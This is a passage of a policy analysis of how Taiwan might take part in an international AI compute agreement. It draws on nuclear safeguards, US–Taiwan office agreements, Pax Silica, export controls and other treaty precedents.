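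Van Doren had been right that the IAEA's Board would not approve new agreements with Taipei. But the letters show that Taiwan's obligations could still grow considerably, even with the PRC in the IAEA, as long as the paperwork did not look like a treaty. An exchange of letters between two officials may not be legally binding, however, so if Taiwan had later withdrawn its consent, the IAEA might have struggled to show which rule Taiwan had broken.

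### The nuclear agreement of 2013

A new US–Taiwan nuclear agreement largely removed that doubt. The American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO), which sign in place of the two governments, concluded it on 20 December 2013. It was to take effect once they had exchanged letters and the 1972 agreement had ended. Under the new agreement, Taiwan accepts IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities, and the Additional Protocol's measures on all material and equipment the agreement covers. Taiwan also gives up enrichment and reprocessing.

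INFCIRC/158 could remain in force only because of the agreement between AIT and TECRO. In Article 15 of that agreement, the two offices "deemed" their text a new superseding agreement within the meaning of Section 1(c) of INFCIRC/158. The IAEA did not sign it, and a strict lawyer might doubt that two unofficial offices can replace an agreement between governments. But Section 1(c) does not specify who has to sign the replacement, and the IAEA has continued its inspections.

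The agreement also fixes the weakness in the fallback by no longer making AIT's inspection rights depend on a finding by the IAEA's Board. The rights now arise as soon as either side learns that the IAEA "for any reason is not or will not be applying safeguards". AIT may then review the design of facilities, require records, install devices and send in its own inspectors. TECRO must find the inspectors acceptable but may not reject them unreasonably, and it may send its own staff with them. The two sides must also agree immediately on replacement safeguards, with or without the IAEA. AIT's rights lapse only when both sides are satisfied that the IAEA is inspecting again under those arrangements.

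Taiwan accepts strict limits in exchange for this certainty. It may not make nuclear material or equipment, or import them from any country, without the prior written consent of both sides. If Taiwan ended or seriously violated a safeguards agreement, the United States could demand the return of everything it had supplied and of any plutonium made with it. Either side can end the agreement on a year's notice, but the main restrictions continue for as long as the material is in Taiwan and still usable.

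### What the IAEA inspects now

The IAEA has changed its name for Taiwan without changing the agreement. Its reports used "China, Republic of" for several years after 1971, and in 1977 the UN Secretary-General added a note to one of them stating Beijing's position. The agency now writes "Taiwan, China". The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 191 states with safeguards agreements in force and adds Taiwan in a footnote, next to a disclaimer about the legal status of any territory. Taipei refused to attend a WTO conference over a similar label, but it has let the inspections continue under this one.

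Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission describes routine inspections, unannounced inspections and "transparency visits". Since 1995 it has kept a nuclear expert at Taipei's representative office in Austria to deal with the IAEA. Defense One reports that the IAEA has reached its "broader conclusion" on Taiwan every year since 2006, meaning it found no diversion of declared material and no sign of undeclared nuclear activity.

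Taiwan has much less to inspect than a country that makes its own nuclear fuel. In 2013 it imported all its fuel and had six working power reactors at three sites, two more under construction, one research reactor, a laboratory for examining used fuel, and storage for spent fuel. The licences of the six reactors were due to expire between 2018 and 2025, but closing a reactor does not end safeguards, because its spent fuel still contains plutonium. Taiwan did not expect to open a permanent repository for that fuel until 2055.

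## Agreements between the US and Taiwanese offices, and Pax Silica

The nuclear inspections continue because AIT and TECRO, the offices that sign in place of the American and Taiwanese governments, renewed the agreement that the inspections depend on. The same offices could make commitments on chips, and to some extent they already have. In February 2026 they signed a trade agreement, not yet in force, that would require Taiwan to prevent advanced chips from being diverted to China.

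### The Taiwan Relations Act

The United States ended diplomatic relations with Taipei on 1 January 1979. Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act that spring so that trade, travel and existing agreements could continue. Four sections of the Act, apart from its best-known provisions on arms sales, explain how Washington and Taipei still make commitments to each other.

Section 4 of the Taiwan Relations Act removes most of the effects of derecognition inside the United States. US laws that refer to foreign countries, states or governments also apply to Taiwan. Section 4(c) keeps in force the agreements that Washington made with the ROC before 1979, unless they are lawfully terminated. This allowed a US appeals court in 1992 to apply a 1946 friendship treaty to a dispute over television copyrights. Section 4 would also help with a compute agreement. For example, if Congress allowed exports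 of chipmaking equipment only to "countries" that accept inspections, Taiwan would count as a country without special wording.

Under Section 6 of the Taiwan Relations Act, when American law allows the President or an agency to make an agreement with Taiwan, they do so through the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT), a non-profit corporation registered in the District of Columbia, to the extent that the President directs. Under Section 10, American officials accept Taiwan's promises from an "instrumentality" that the President considers able to give them. That instrumentality is the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO). It was previously called the Coordination Council for North American Affairs, and AIT lists a January 1995 agreement on the name change.

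Section 12 requires the Secretary of State to send Congress the text of every agreement AIT makes. Each agreement also needs any congressional approval it would have needed if a government agency had signed it, so the executive could not avoid a required vote on a compute agreement by having AIT sign it.

AIT lists agreements the offices have made through this channel on passports, product safety and trafficking in nuclear materials. In 2006 the offices signed a declaration on the Container Security Initiative, under which American customs officers work at foreign ports to identify risky cargo bound for the United States. Taiwan has therefore already accepted foreign officials checking shipments at its ports, though only for US-bound goods.

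### Who is bound

Under American law, an AIT agreement commits the executive branch within the President's existing powers. It changes the law courts apply only if Congress has passed a statute giving it that effect. It can also end quickly. President Carter gave notice in December 1978 to end the mutual defence treaty with Taiwan, and a year later the Supreme Court threw out a challenge by Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress.

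American courts have also considered whether a treaty that Beijing has joined covers Taiwan. In *Mingtai v. United Parcel Service* (1999), a Taiwanese insurer sued over a parcel that UPS had lost between Taiwan and California. The court followed the American government's view that the PRC's membership of the Warsaw Convention on air transport did not bind Taiwan. Washington would have to reverse this long-standing position to accept Beijing's signature on a compute agreement as covering TSMC.

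Taiwan's constitutional court ruled in 1993 that the legislature must generally approve international agreements that affect important national matters or people's rights and duties, whatever the agreements are called. An agreement that let foreign inspectors into private factories would almost certainly need its approval. The legislature might also have to amend other laws before officials could carry out the agreement.

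Lawyers disagree most about how international law treats these agreements. If the offices are treated as the private bodies they formally are, their agreements look more like contracts than treaties. The other view is that the offices act as agents of the two governments, so the agreements bind those governments. Official texts support both readings. USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* describes an agreement that the United States and Taiwan reached "under the auspices of" the offices, whereas the agreement itself names the offices as the parties.

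The second view fits the substance better, because a representative office in Washington cannot write Taiwan's export laws or prosecute a smuggler. The Taiwanese law professor Ching-Fu Lin even calls one of the new export-control duties a "treaty obligation" in *The Security Architecture of the Taiwan-US Trade Deal*, an article on the site QOSHE. But a tribunal is unlikely to settle the matter, since the trade agreement does not provide for one. A compute agreement could remove most of the doubt with a sentence in which each office confirms that it has authority to bind the officials it represents.

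### The trade agreement of February 2026

The offices signed the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade on 12 February 2026. Its full title presents it as an agreement between AIT and TECRO, not between two governments. The text likewise refers to "the authorities of the territory represented by TECRO", where a treaty would say "the government of Taiwan", and defines that territory by Taiwan's WTO name. The offices' earlier trade agreement, which WTI's *Taiwan* (2023) reproduces, gives the WTO name in a footnote.

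Each office acts through a "Designated Representative". For AIT this is the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), and for TECRO it is the Office of Trade Negotiations in Taiwan's cabinet. The term also covers any other authority with power over a subject. A duty to license exports therefore applies to the officials who issue licences, even though the text never names them. A compute agreement could define the term the same way to cover the officials who would let inspectors into a fab.

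The text is very precise despite its awkward form. Taiwan must allow up to 90 parts per billion of ractopamine, a feed additive, in certain kinds of beef offal. It must accept American approvals of medical devices within six months. It must also make its labour inspections on fishing vessels unannounced and train the inspectors. AIT and TECRO were able to agree on how Taiwan inspects fishing vessels, so they could presumably agree on how it inspects chip plants.

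Article 5.4(5) of the agreement also affirms the earlier trade agreement's rules on customs cooperation, exchanges of confidential information and "compliance visits", and applies them to companies that evade duties. These rules are the closest the agreement comes to allowing inspections of a factory's books, but their purpose is to check customs compliance, and the text does not extend them to counting wafers.

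### The duties on chips

Article 5.2(2) contains the main duty on chips, which is that Taiwan must issue additional rules to prevent "advanced semiconductors and related equipment", advanced computing items, machine tools and other critical technologies from being diverted to "covered nations". The term "covered nations" comes from an American defence procurement law, and Lin lists them as China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

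Diversion usually means that a buyer obtains a chip lawfully and then passes it to someone who is not allowed to have it. Lin cites a case from a few weeks after the signing, in which American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, one of them a Taiwanese national in its Taiwan office, with smuggling $2.5 billion of servers containing NVIDIA chips to China through South-East Asia. Taiwan can question an exporter at home, but it has no police in the countries where middlemen resell the servers. New Taiwanese rules would therefore work much better alongside the draft compute agreement's proposed register, which would track each chip to a data centre.

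The rest of Article 5.2 adds further duties, several of which matter for a compute agreement.

| Paragraph | What Taiwan must do | Consequence for a compute agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | Align its export controls with American ones | Taiwan's rules could change quickly, but Washington would write them |
| 4 | Set up administrative and criminal enforcement | Officials could punish false declarations as well as smuggling, if the law covered both |
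| 5 | Reform its laws to control unlisted items and intangible technology | Controls could reach chip designs and know-how |
| 6 | Consult on restricting deals with entities on American blacklists | Buyers approved by an international body might still be on Washington's lists |
| 9 | Avoid science and technology cooperation with the authorities of "countries of concern", especially on AI | Taiwan might be unable to work with Chinese experts |

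Paragraph 3 singles out the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which the United States requires licences for some goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. TSMC must already comply with it. Lin argues that Washington and Taipei had depended too much on one company's compliance, and that the agreement makes both governments responsible for enforcement. That would be an improvement for inspectors, who need support from officials with legal powers.

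However, the duty on diversion is vague, and far less exact than the rules on beef. Article 5.2(2) has no deadline, does not define "advanced semiconductors", and does not require Taiwan to report how many chips it makes or who buys them. The offices could add this detail by amendment, but the agreement as signed is a promise to regulate, with no system for checking the result.

Some of its other terms could hinder a compute agreement that included China. Paragraph 9 forbids Taiwan from entering "any agreements, partnerships, or other similar arrangements" for scientific cooperation with the authorities of countries of concern. The agreement's definitions do not name these countries, but China is surely one. A technical body in which Taiwanese and Chinese engineers worked out how to count chips could well fall under this ban.

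Two more articles let the United States end the agreement and restore its tariff if Taiwan makes certain deals with a covered nation. Article 5.4(6) applies to new bilateral free trade or preferential economic agreements. Lin infers from the word "bilateral" that Washington does not intend to exclude Taiwan from larger agreements that include China. But Article 4.3, on digital trade agreements, does not contain that word. A compute agreement with rules on selling computing power across borders might count as a digital trade agreement, even if dozens of governments signed it.

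Washington would presumably not punish Taiwan for joining an agreement that the United States itself negotiated. Even so, Taipei should ask for a written exemption before signing anything. Article 7.3 allows the offices to amend their agreement in writing, so the exemption would not need a new treaty.

### Approval and the tariff ruling

The agreement takes effect the day after the second office reports that its side has finished its internal procedures. Those procedures differ. BowerGroupAsia's *US, Taiwan Sign Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* explains that the American tariff rate was to take effect through a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, while Taiwan's cabinet had to seek its legislature's approval. For the earlier trade agreement, which the offices signed in June 2023, Congress passed an implementation act, and USTR had to certify to Congress that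 Taiwan had taken the necessary measures. That agreement came into force on 10 December 2024.

The shorter American route ran into trouble in February 2026, when the Supreme Court found that the "reciprocal" tariffs imposed under an executive order of April 2025 had no legal basis. The United States had promised Taiwan a rate of 15% under that order, including the ordinary duty. According to 東森美洲電視's *快訊／美公布14國301調查！台灣獲最低「15%不疊加」* (2026), the administration then opened two investigations under Section 301, a different trade law, to replace the tariffs.

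The second investigation produced a proposal on 25 November 2026. It recommends a 15% rate for Taiwan, the same as for Japan, South Korea and the EU, or 25% if consultations go badly. Taipei is confident it will get the lower rate. The public can comment until 5 January 2027, and hearings begin on 25 January.

Vice-Premier Cheng Li-chun said on 26 November that the cabinet would send the agreement and a memorandum on investment to the legislature once the American procedure had ended and Taiwan had secured its 15% rate (Newtalk reported). Economics Minister Kung Ming-hsin added that Taiwan would then have to amend its tariff law before its own tariff cuts could take effect. So as of early December 2026, ten months after the signing, the obligation on chip diversion is not yet binding.

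A compute agreement that depended on a similar bargain could face the same delay. Taiwan accepted duties on chips in an agreement whose main reward was a lower tariff on other goods. The court's ruling did not affect the separate national-security tariffs on chips and electronics, which make up more than 70% of Taiwan's exports to the United States. Taiwan's reward for accepting inspections should be something no American court can remove, such as a vote on the rules or reliable access to Dutch and Japanese chipmaking equipment.

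Even if the agreement comes into force, Article 7.6 lets either office end it on six months' notice without the other's consent, although Lin describes this general exit clause as "consensual". The office that is leaving must offer consultations first, but only "when practicable". Six months would give other governments some warning, but not enough time to build another way of counting Taiwan's chips.

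### Pax Silica

Pax Silica comes closest to testing how governments might include Taiwan in an agreement on AI supply chains. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on secure supplies of minerals, energy, chips and AI infrastructure. Beijing is not a member and has no veto. Taiwan makes most of these chips, but it was only a "guest contributor" at the launch and did not sign the declaration.

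Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who leads the initiative, said at the time that Taiwan had been involved and had contributed. When a reporter asked whether it could become a full participant, he asked for "a little bit of room to let sensitive conversations unfold on a bilateral basis". *Taiwan, U.S. hold sixth Economic Prosperity Partnership Dialogue* (Hou, 2026) covers this exchange and what followed.

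On 27 January 2026, after talks in Washington between Helberg and Kung, AIT and TECRO signed a joint statement endorsing the declaration's principles. Helberg called it a "major milestone" but gave no date for Taiwan's entry. The declaration had 11 signatories by then, three more than at the launch.

The group grew much faster in June. Taiwan Sun's *US State Department to pilot AI supply chain platform in Panama* (2026) counts ten new signatories, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, for a total of 24. It lists Taiwan separately, as having endorsed the principles. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026) counts nine and describes Taiwan as a "non-signatory participant". A deputy minister of digital affairs represented Taiwan at the summit. Taiwan does not appear to have signed the declaration since.

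Legal status cannot explain why Taiwan has not signed, because the declaration is not a treaty and the EU, which is not a state, was able to sign. Helberg's remark suggests that Washington wanted to settle bilateral matters with Taipei first. That was plausible in December 2025, when the two were still negotiating on trade and investment. But they signed the investment memorandum in January and the trade agreement in February, and Taiwan was still not a signatory to the declaration in June.

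Two other explanations seem more likely, though American officials have confirmed neither. The United States may have wanted to avoid a new quarrel with China over including Taiwan's name on a document signed by governments. Or some of the signatories may have been unwilling to sign alongside Taiwan. Countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan have close ties with China and little to gain from offending it. In either case, governments appear to have kept Taiwan at a distance to avoid a reaction from China, even though China had no say in the decision.

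Taipei clearly wants to be included. It sent its economics minister to sign the joint statement and a deputy minister to a summit where it was not a signatory. Because the declaration is non-binding, signing a separate statement puts Taiwan at little disadvantage in practice, since it has endorsed the same principles and attends the same meetings. The disadvantage would be much greater in a binding agreement, because the other signatories promised Taiwan nothing when AIT and TECRO signed their statement, and Taiwan gained no formal say over later changes to the declaration.

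Beijing has recently criticized the export controls themselves. On 4 November 2026, Zhu Fenglian of China's Taiwan Affairs Office responded to reports that Taipei might tighten its controls on advanced chips. She accused Taiwan's governing party of following Washington at the expense of the island's industry, according to *Mainland slams Taiwan's DPP authorities for sacrificing island's interests to follow US* (蔺, 2026). Her complaint was about lost trade and the containment of China, not Pax Silica. A compute agreement would answer part of that complaint if it limited American and Chinese chips equally, but not if it extended the current controls.

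One of the initiative's projects could help track chips. At the June summit Helberg announced PaxPass, a platform to verify cargo, assess risks and speed trusted shipments through customs. Washington has committed $50 million to it. The State Department also plans a pilot in Panama that would record the origin of chips and other AI goods and connect to the tracking systems of ports and shippers. If the pilot works, the department wants to extend it to other Pax Silica "countries and economies", a phrase broad enough to include Taiwan. The record would be far more useful if it began when chips left the fab rather than when they reached Panama.

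### Relying on Washington's word

The channel between AIT and TECRO would be useful for a compute agreement because it already exists, it can carry detailed duties, and Beijing cannot block it. It also reaches the only authorities able to grant access to a Taiwanese fab. But the two offices owe these duties only to each other, so no other government could enforce them. Under Article 7.4 of the trade agreement, an office that suspects a breach may "take action in accordance with its law". If Taiwan broke a similar promise on chips, Washington could respond or do nothing, and Tokyo, The Hague and Beijing could only complain to Washington.

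America's allies might accept that, because they already rely on American export controls. They could also sign matching agreements with Taipei through their own representative offices. China probably would not accept it, because the trade agreement requires Taiwan to keep chips from China and ties Taiwan's rules to lists that Washington can change whenever it likes.

The nuclear precedent is less reassuring for chips, where American and Chinese interests conflict. Both countries wanted to prevent a Taiwanese bomb, so Beijing had some reason to trust American supervision. But American companies are among the largest buyers of TSMC's AI chips, and undeclared production would most likely end up in American data centres. Beijing would be asking its main rival to report on chips that the rival itself had received, and would struggle to tell an honest report from a false one unless someone else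 had counted the chips.

American officials have a similar reason not to rely on their own channel alone. If China suspected that Taiwan's figures were false, it could use that suspicion as an excuse to hide its own chips, and Washington would have no neutral evidence to offer in response. AIT and TECRO could avoid this by agreeing that Taiwan must admit inspectors from an international secretariat and send the secretariat the same production reports that Washington receives. Beijing would still depend on Washington to keep that agreement in force, but it would not have to rely on Washington's count of the chips.

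## Complying with agreements it cannot join

Taiwan can also adhere to an agreement unilaterally, by writing the agreement's rules into its own law and declaring that it will follow them. Scher and colleagues suggested such declarations for chips. Taiwan already does this with rules on chemical weapons, the ozone layer and exports of sensitive technology, with very different results.

### When a declaration binds

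In 1974 the International Court of Justice held France to its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, although France had signed nothing. The International Law Commission (2006), a UN body of legal experts, drew on this and similar cases to set out when a declaration creates a legal obligation. The government must make it publicly and show that it intends to be bound. The speaker must have the power to commit the country, which a president, prime minister or foreign minister has automatically. The terms must be clear and specific, and if their scope is in doubt, the narrower reading applies. A government may not revoke such a declaration arbitrarily, especially if others have relied on it.

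Taipei's statements on chemical weapons would probably fail these tests. Since 1994 it has expressed support for the "purposes and goals" of the Chemical Weapons Convention, wording too vague to enforce. In December 1998 a defence ministry spokesman said Taiwan would follow the convention's rules, according to FAS's *Chemical Weapons*, but a spokesman cannot normally commit a government. Both statements look like policy, which Taipei is free to change. A Taiwanese law that copies a treaty is firmer, because companies must obey it, but it is not a promise to other governments and the legislature can repeal it.

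The commission's principles also refer only to "States". Governments that already make binding agreements with Taipei could reasonably apply them to Taiwan's declarations. Beijing would not, and the International Court of Justice could not settle the matter, because only states can bring cases there. A declaration also imposes no duties on others unless they clearly accept them.

In the strongest version for chips, Taiwan's president would issue a declaration listing the articles Taiwan accepts and promising long notice before any withdrawal. The legislature would pass a matching law so that officials could make TSMC comply.

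### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has been in force since 1997 and has 193 parties. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Many of the chemicals they monitor have ordinary uses, so the convention sorts chemicals into three "schedules" by risk.

Rautenbach and Kumar's *Chemical Weapons Convention* explains that the treaty's rules on trade with non-parties depend on a chemical's schedule. Parties may not send non-parties any Schedule 1 chemicals, such as the nerve agent sarin. Since 29 April 2000 the ban has also covered Schedule 2, which includes chemicals with limited commercial uses. Parties may still sell Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses in bulk, if the recipient state certifies who will use them and for what.

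In an interview reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *The 2008 Chemical Weapons Convention Review Conference* (2008), Rogelio Pfirter, then head of the OPCW, called these limits "a big inducement" to join. They cannot induce Taiwan to join, because it is not able to, and the same is true of the draft compute agreement's rule on non-parties.

Taiwan has set up much of what a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention would need. A government table from July 2013, on the Nuclear Safety Commission's website, lists the economics ministry as Taiwan's national authority for the convention. It also lists Taiwanese laws on making, storing and transporting dangerous chemicals, but the row for reports to the OPCW is blank.

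The American Institute in Taiwan's *CWC-Restricted Chemicals in Taiwan* (2007), a leaked cable, reports that the Schedule 2 ban had also, perversely, left China as Taiwan's only acknowledged foreign supplier of these chemicals. Taiwanese factories used them to make semiconductors. Beijing called the shipments "internal transfers" rather than exports, so in its view the ban did not apply. Schedule 3 chemicals were also easier to buy from China, because Chinese sellers accepted a certificate from a private industry association, while other parties needed an official one from Taipei. China supplied about half of Taiwan's Schedule 3 imports.

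Yet if China's membership covered Taiwan, Beijing would have to declare the island's chemical plants and open them to inspection, which it cannot do. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), a page from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that the OPCW had carried out 710 inspections in China by March 2025. The page has a heading on how the convention applies in Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, but the text below it describes arrangements only for Hong Kong and Macao.

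Beijing could make the same argument about chips. If a Chinese company bought AI chips directly from a Taiwanese fab, Beijing could claim that nobody had exported them. The OPCW's definition of an export would not prevent this, because it requires the goods to go to "another State". A compute agreement should instead define an export as any movement of chips out of the area that one customs authority controls.

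The lack of inspections also leaves room for suspicion. FAS mentions persistent public reports of a Taiwanese chemical weapons programme, which the defence ministry denied. In 2007 the American Institute in Taiwan saw no sign of one but warned that the total lack of outside monitoring made it harder to be sure.

### The Montreal Protocol

Adherence has worked better with the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which governments phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and in solvents for cleaning electronics. Parties must report on production and require licenses for imports and exports, according to the WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer*.

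Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol restricts trade with non-parties. From 1990 parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties, and a ban on exports to them followed. The article also provided for a ban on products containing CFCs, and asked parties to consider banning products made with CFCs but not containing them. That last ban could have badly hurt Taiwan's electronics industry, but the parties decided in 1993 that it was not feasible.

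Taiwan began to regulate the chemicals on the protocol's list in 1993. The threat to its exports was probably a strong reason for doing so, although manufacturers elsewhere were switching to substitutes too. *Environmental Policies and Countermeasures for Phase-Out of Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2024) follows the phase-out over the next three decades. In February 2025 Taipei responded to a 2016 amendment to the protocol by announcing rules on hydrofluorocarbons, the greenhouse gases that replaced many of the older chemicals (Taiwan Today's *MOENV announces new regulations on HFCs* (2025)). That June it proposed cutting consumption of another group, HCFCs, to zero from the start of 2026, according to ChemRadar's *Taiwan Revises HCFCs Management Regulations, Aims for Zero Consumption by 2026* (2025). The protocol gives developed countries until 2030 to do this.

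Formally, these are still domestic rules. Taiwan's WTO notice of its import ban, *Chinese Taipei #5967 (v.1)*, cites a Taiwanese regulation named after the Montreal Protocol. But the notice justifies the ban under the WTO's exception for protecting health and leaves the field for commitments outside the WTO blank.

Paragraph 8 of Article 4 is the most useful part of the protocol for a compute agreement. It allows parties to trade with a non-party that has submitted data showing its compliance, if a meeting of the parties finds that it fully complies with the controls. The paragraph applies to "any State", so using it for Taiwan would reopen the argument about Taiwan's status. A compute agreement could apply to "any producer" instead.

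### Export-control groups and Taiwan's own law

Governments coordinate export controls through four informal groups. The broadest is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and "dual-use" goods, meaning civilian goods with military uses. The other three cover missiles, nuclear supplies, and chemical and biological weapons. Members agree on lists of goods to control, but each government issues its own licences, and no inspectors check the results.

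Taiwan belongs to none of these export control agreements but bases its controls on their lists, according to *Taiwan Export Control Information*, from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Since 2009 it has done this by adopting the EU's lists. Its Foreign Trade Act is the legal basis for controlling "strategic high-tech commodities", and Ministry of Economic Affairs regulations put the ministry's International Trade Administration in charge. Exporters have to check several lists.

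| List | What it covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use goods and technology | Civilian goods with military uses, including some chipmaking equipment | EU list |
| Military goods | Weapons and related equipment | EU list |
| Restrictions on exports to China | 12 kinds of chipmaking equipment, including etchers and lithography machines | Taiwan's government |
| Named buyers | 10,844 companies, people and other entities in June 2025 | Mainly UN Security Council and friendly governments |

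A company needs a permit to send any strategic high-tech commodity to a restricted country (IEA's *Strategic High-tech Commodities*). Since 2004, a "catch-all" rule has also allowed officials to control other goods based on who will use them and how.

Taiwan added 601 entries to its list of named buyers in June 2025. They included Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, and SMIC, China's largest foundry (WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China's Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025)). Taiwanese firms must get a permit before shipping controlled items to a listed buyer, but such shipments are not completely banned (MLex's *Taiwan includes Huawei, SMIC on strategic high-tech export-control list* (2025)). The immediate effect seems to have been small because local companies had already pulled back (TrendForce's *Taiwan Adds Huawei and SMIC to Export Control List* (2025)).

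In November 2025 the ministry proposed adding 18 items to the dual-use controls, covering advanced 3D printers, advanced semiconductor equipment and quantum computers (Taipei Times). The ministry said the revisions were meant to comply with the Wassenaar Arrangement (The Japan Times, 2025). They took effect on 11 February 2026, according to Hamamoto's guide for exporters, *Taiwan SHTC List*. AIT and TECRO signed their trade agreement, which has broader duties on chips, the next day.

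*Taiwan's Export Control System* (2017), by non-proliferation researchers, judged the system strong and modern but warned that Taiwan's isolation made it a target for illicit trade. When Taiwan copies control lists, it also accepts rules that others wrote. Hsu and Reynolds argue in *Building a Silicon Consensus between the United States and Its Allies* (2024) that the Wassenaar Arrangement is inadequate for advanced chips, and they propose a new alliance in which Taiwan would help shape export policy. If Taiwan followed a compute agreement from outside, it would again have to accept others' rules, because members would have to keep revising what counts as an AI chip.

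### The server case of August 2026

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung charged nine people, including an NVIDIA manager and two people from Super Micro, over exports to China of servers containing NVIDIA's B300 chips. According to the prosecutors, 74 servers reached China, of which 50 went through Indonesia, 16 went directly, and eight went through Japan and Hong Kong. Another 56 never left Taiwan (AP, *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China*, 2026).

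Servers of this type usually hold eight chips, so each would have roughly the computing power of 16 H100s. The draft compute agreement requires registration above that level, so a register should have included almost all of these servers.

The companies' own checks failed. According to the prosecutors, staff had to visit any customer who ordered more than eight high-end servers. The defendants allegedly got round the checks with forged documents and a staged audit of a fake data centre (Mills (2026), in *AI Chip Smuggling Nets Nvidia Manager in Taiwan*). Independent inspectors would have been harder to fool, especially if they returned later to see whether the servers were still there.

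The charges also exposed a gap in Taiwanese law, because breaking American chip controls is not itself a crime in Taiwan, Mills reports. Prosecutors instead charged eight of the defendants with breach of trust and forging documents, and three with embezzlement as well (The Korea Times' *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026)). Copying the EU's list might not have helped, because it does not cover this trade either, according to The Next Web's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026). If Taiwan declared that it would follow a compute agreement, it would need to make breaches themselves a crime, because a smuggler who did not deceive anyone or forge anything might otherwise escape punishment.

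Taiwan would also need other governments' data to catch such schemes. The OPCW compares one party's declared exports with the other's declared imports, and writes to both when the figures differ. The same comparison for chips could have shown that servers sent to Indonesia never reached a data centre there. As a non-party, Taiwan would have to submit its figures without any right to see Indonesia's.

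### Inviting inspectors and trading as a party

Taiwan could make up for some of these weaknesses by inviting inspectors. In March 2007 American diplomats asked Taiwanese officials about inspections of civilian and military chemical plants and storage sites by Australia, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States. The officials reacted positively, according to the American Institute in Taiwan, but ruled out inspectors from China and said the idea would need approval at the highest level. No such inspections appear to have followed. Taiwan may be just as willing to open its fabs, but inspections that excluded China would satisfy Beijing only if it trusted the inspectors.

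Taiwan could also withdraw an invitation at any time. A declaration that met the commission's tests would make withdrawal harder, particularly if other governments had relied on it by continuing to sell equipment to TSMC.

In return, members could agree to treat a compliant non-member as a party for trade purposes, as Article 4(8) of the Montreal Protocol allows. The main difficulty is who decides that Taiwan complies. Under the draft compute agreement's consensus rule, Beijing could block the finding and leave Taiwan under a trade ban even if it complied fully. The drafters could instead let the inspectorate make the finding, which would stand unless the Executive Council unanimously rejected it. The WTO adopts dispute rulings on this principle. But Washington could then prevent a rejection even after Taiwan had broken the rules, so the inspectorate would also need the power to suspend its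 own finding.

Without such a clause, Taipei would have only a weak legal defence against a trade ban. It could complain to the WTO, but governments would more likely defend a ban on chip trade under the security exception than under the exceptions for health and the environment. The security exception lacks the others' rule against unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail.

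Members could also choose to share data with Taiwan and consult it before changing the rules, but they would have no obligation to do either and could stop after any dispute. Getting a vote as a non-member would be even harder. A vote may matter most to Taiwan, because members could lower the cap on chip output and Taiwan would already have promised to comply.

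## What Beijing has accepted, and what it would object to

Almost every way of including Taiwan in a compute agreement depends on Beijing's consent, or at least its restraint. Chinese officials protest nearly all official contact with Taipei, yet the PRC participates alongside Taiwan in trade, finance and fisheries bodies. The arrangements Beijing has tolerated are a better guide than its protests to what it might accept in a compute agreement.

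### Stated conditions

Beijing set out its terms in the PRC State Council's *The Taiwan Question and “Reunification” of China*, a white paper of August 1993. The paper starts from the premise that nobody can divide or share a state's sovereignty, so only one central government can represent China. A second white paper, *The One-China Principle and the Taiwan Issue* (2000), repeats the terms with small changes. Together they contain four conditions:

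- The PRC takes part as the sovereign state, and Taiwan only as a region of China.
- The organisation must be one that accepts regions as members.
- Beijing must first agree to the form of Taiwan's participation.
- Each arrangement is a special case and not a "model" for other organisations.

The 1993 paper named two special cases, APEC and the Asian Development Bank (ADB), a regional lender that Taiwan helped found in 1966. The 2000 paper added the WTO. Beijing has since sat with Taiwan in several fisheries commissions too, although it denies that the earlier cases are a model.

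### Eight arrangements compared

The last column of this table is a judgement, since Beijing has not published its own.

| Regime | Taiwan's name | Who came first | Limit on rank | Who invites Taiwan | Can Taiwan lose access? | China's loss if Taiwan stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADB | Taipei, China | Taiwan, by 20 years | None known | Nobody (member) | Not at Beijing's wish alone | Little |
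| APEC | Chinese Taipei | Together | No president or foreign minister | The host | Not its seat, but a host can obstruct | Little |
| WTO | Customs territory, or Chinese Taipei | China, by three weeks | Dispute over its mission's title | The host, for ministerial conferences | Not its seat, but a host can obstruct | Trade rules that bind a major supplier |
| Pacific tuna commission | Chinese Taipei | Roughly together | Cannot hold the chair | Nobody (member) | No | Catch limits on a rival fleet |
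| Kimberley Process | Chinese Taipei | Roughly together | Not a participant | The chair | Yes, to meetings | Very little |
| World Health Assembly | Chinese Taipei | China, by decades | Senior officials barred from technical meetings | The Director-General | Yes, and it did | Some warning of outbreaks |
| ICAO assembly | Chinese Taipei | China, by decades | Guests only | The council's president | Yes, and it did | Some flight data |
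| IAEA inspections | Republic of China, now "Taiwan, China" | Taiwan, by 12 years | "Non-governmental" relations | Nobody | Only if the Board or a party acts | Knowledge of any weapons work |

In practice, Beijing has accepted looser terms than its stated conditions. The IAEA admits only states, and its agreement with Taipei still names the Republic of China as a party. The arrangement that brought Taiwan into the Pacific tuna commission calls it a fishing entity, not a region of China.

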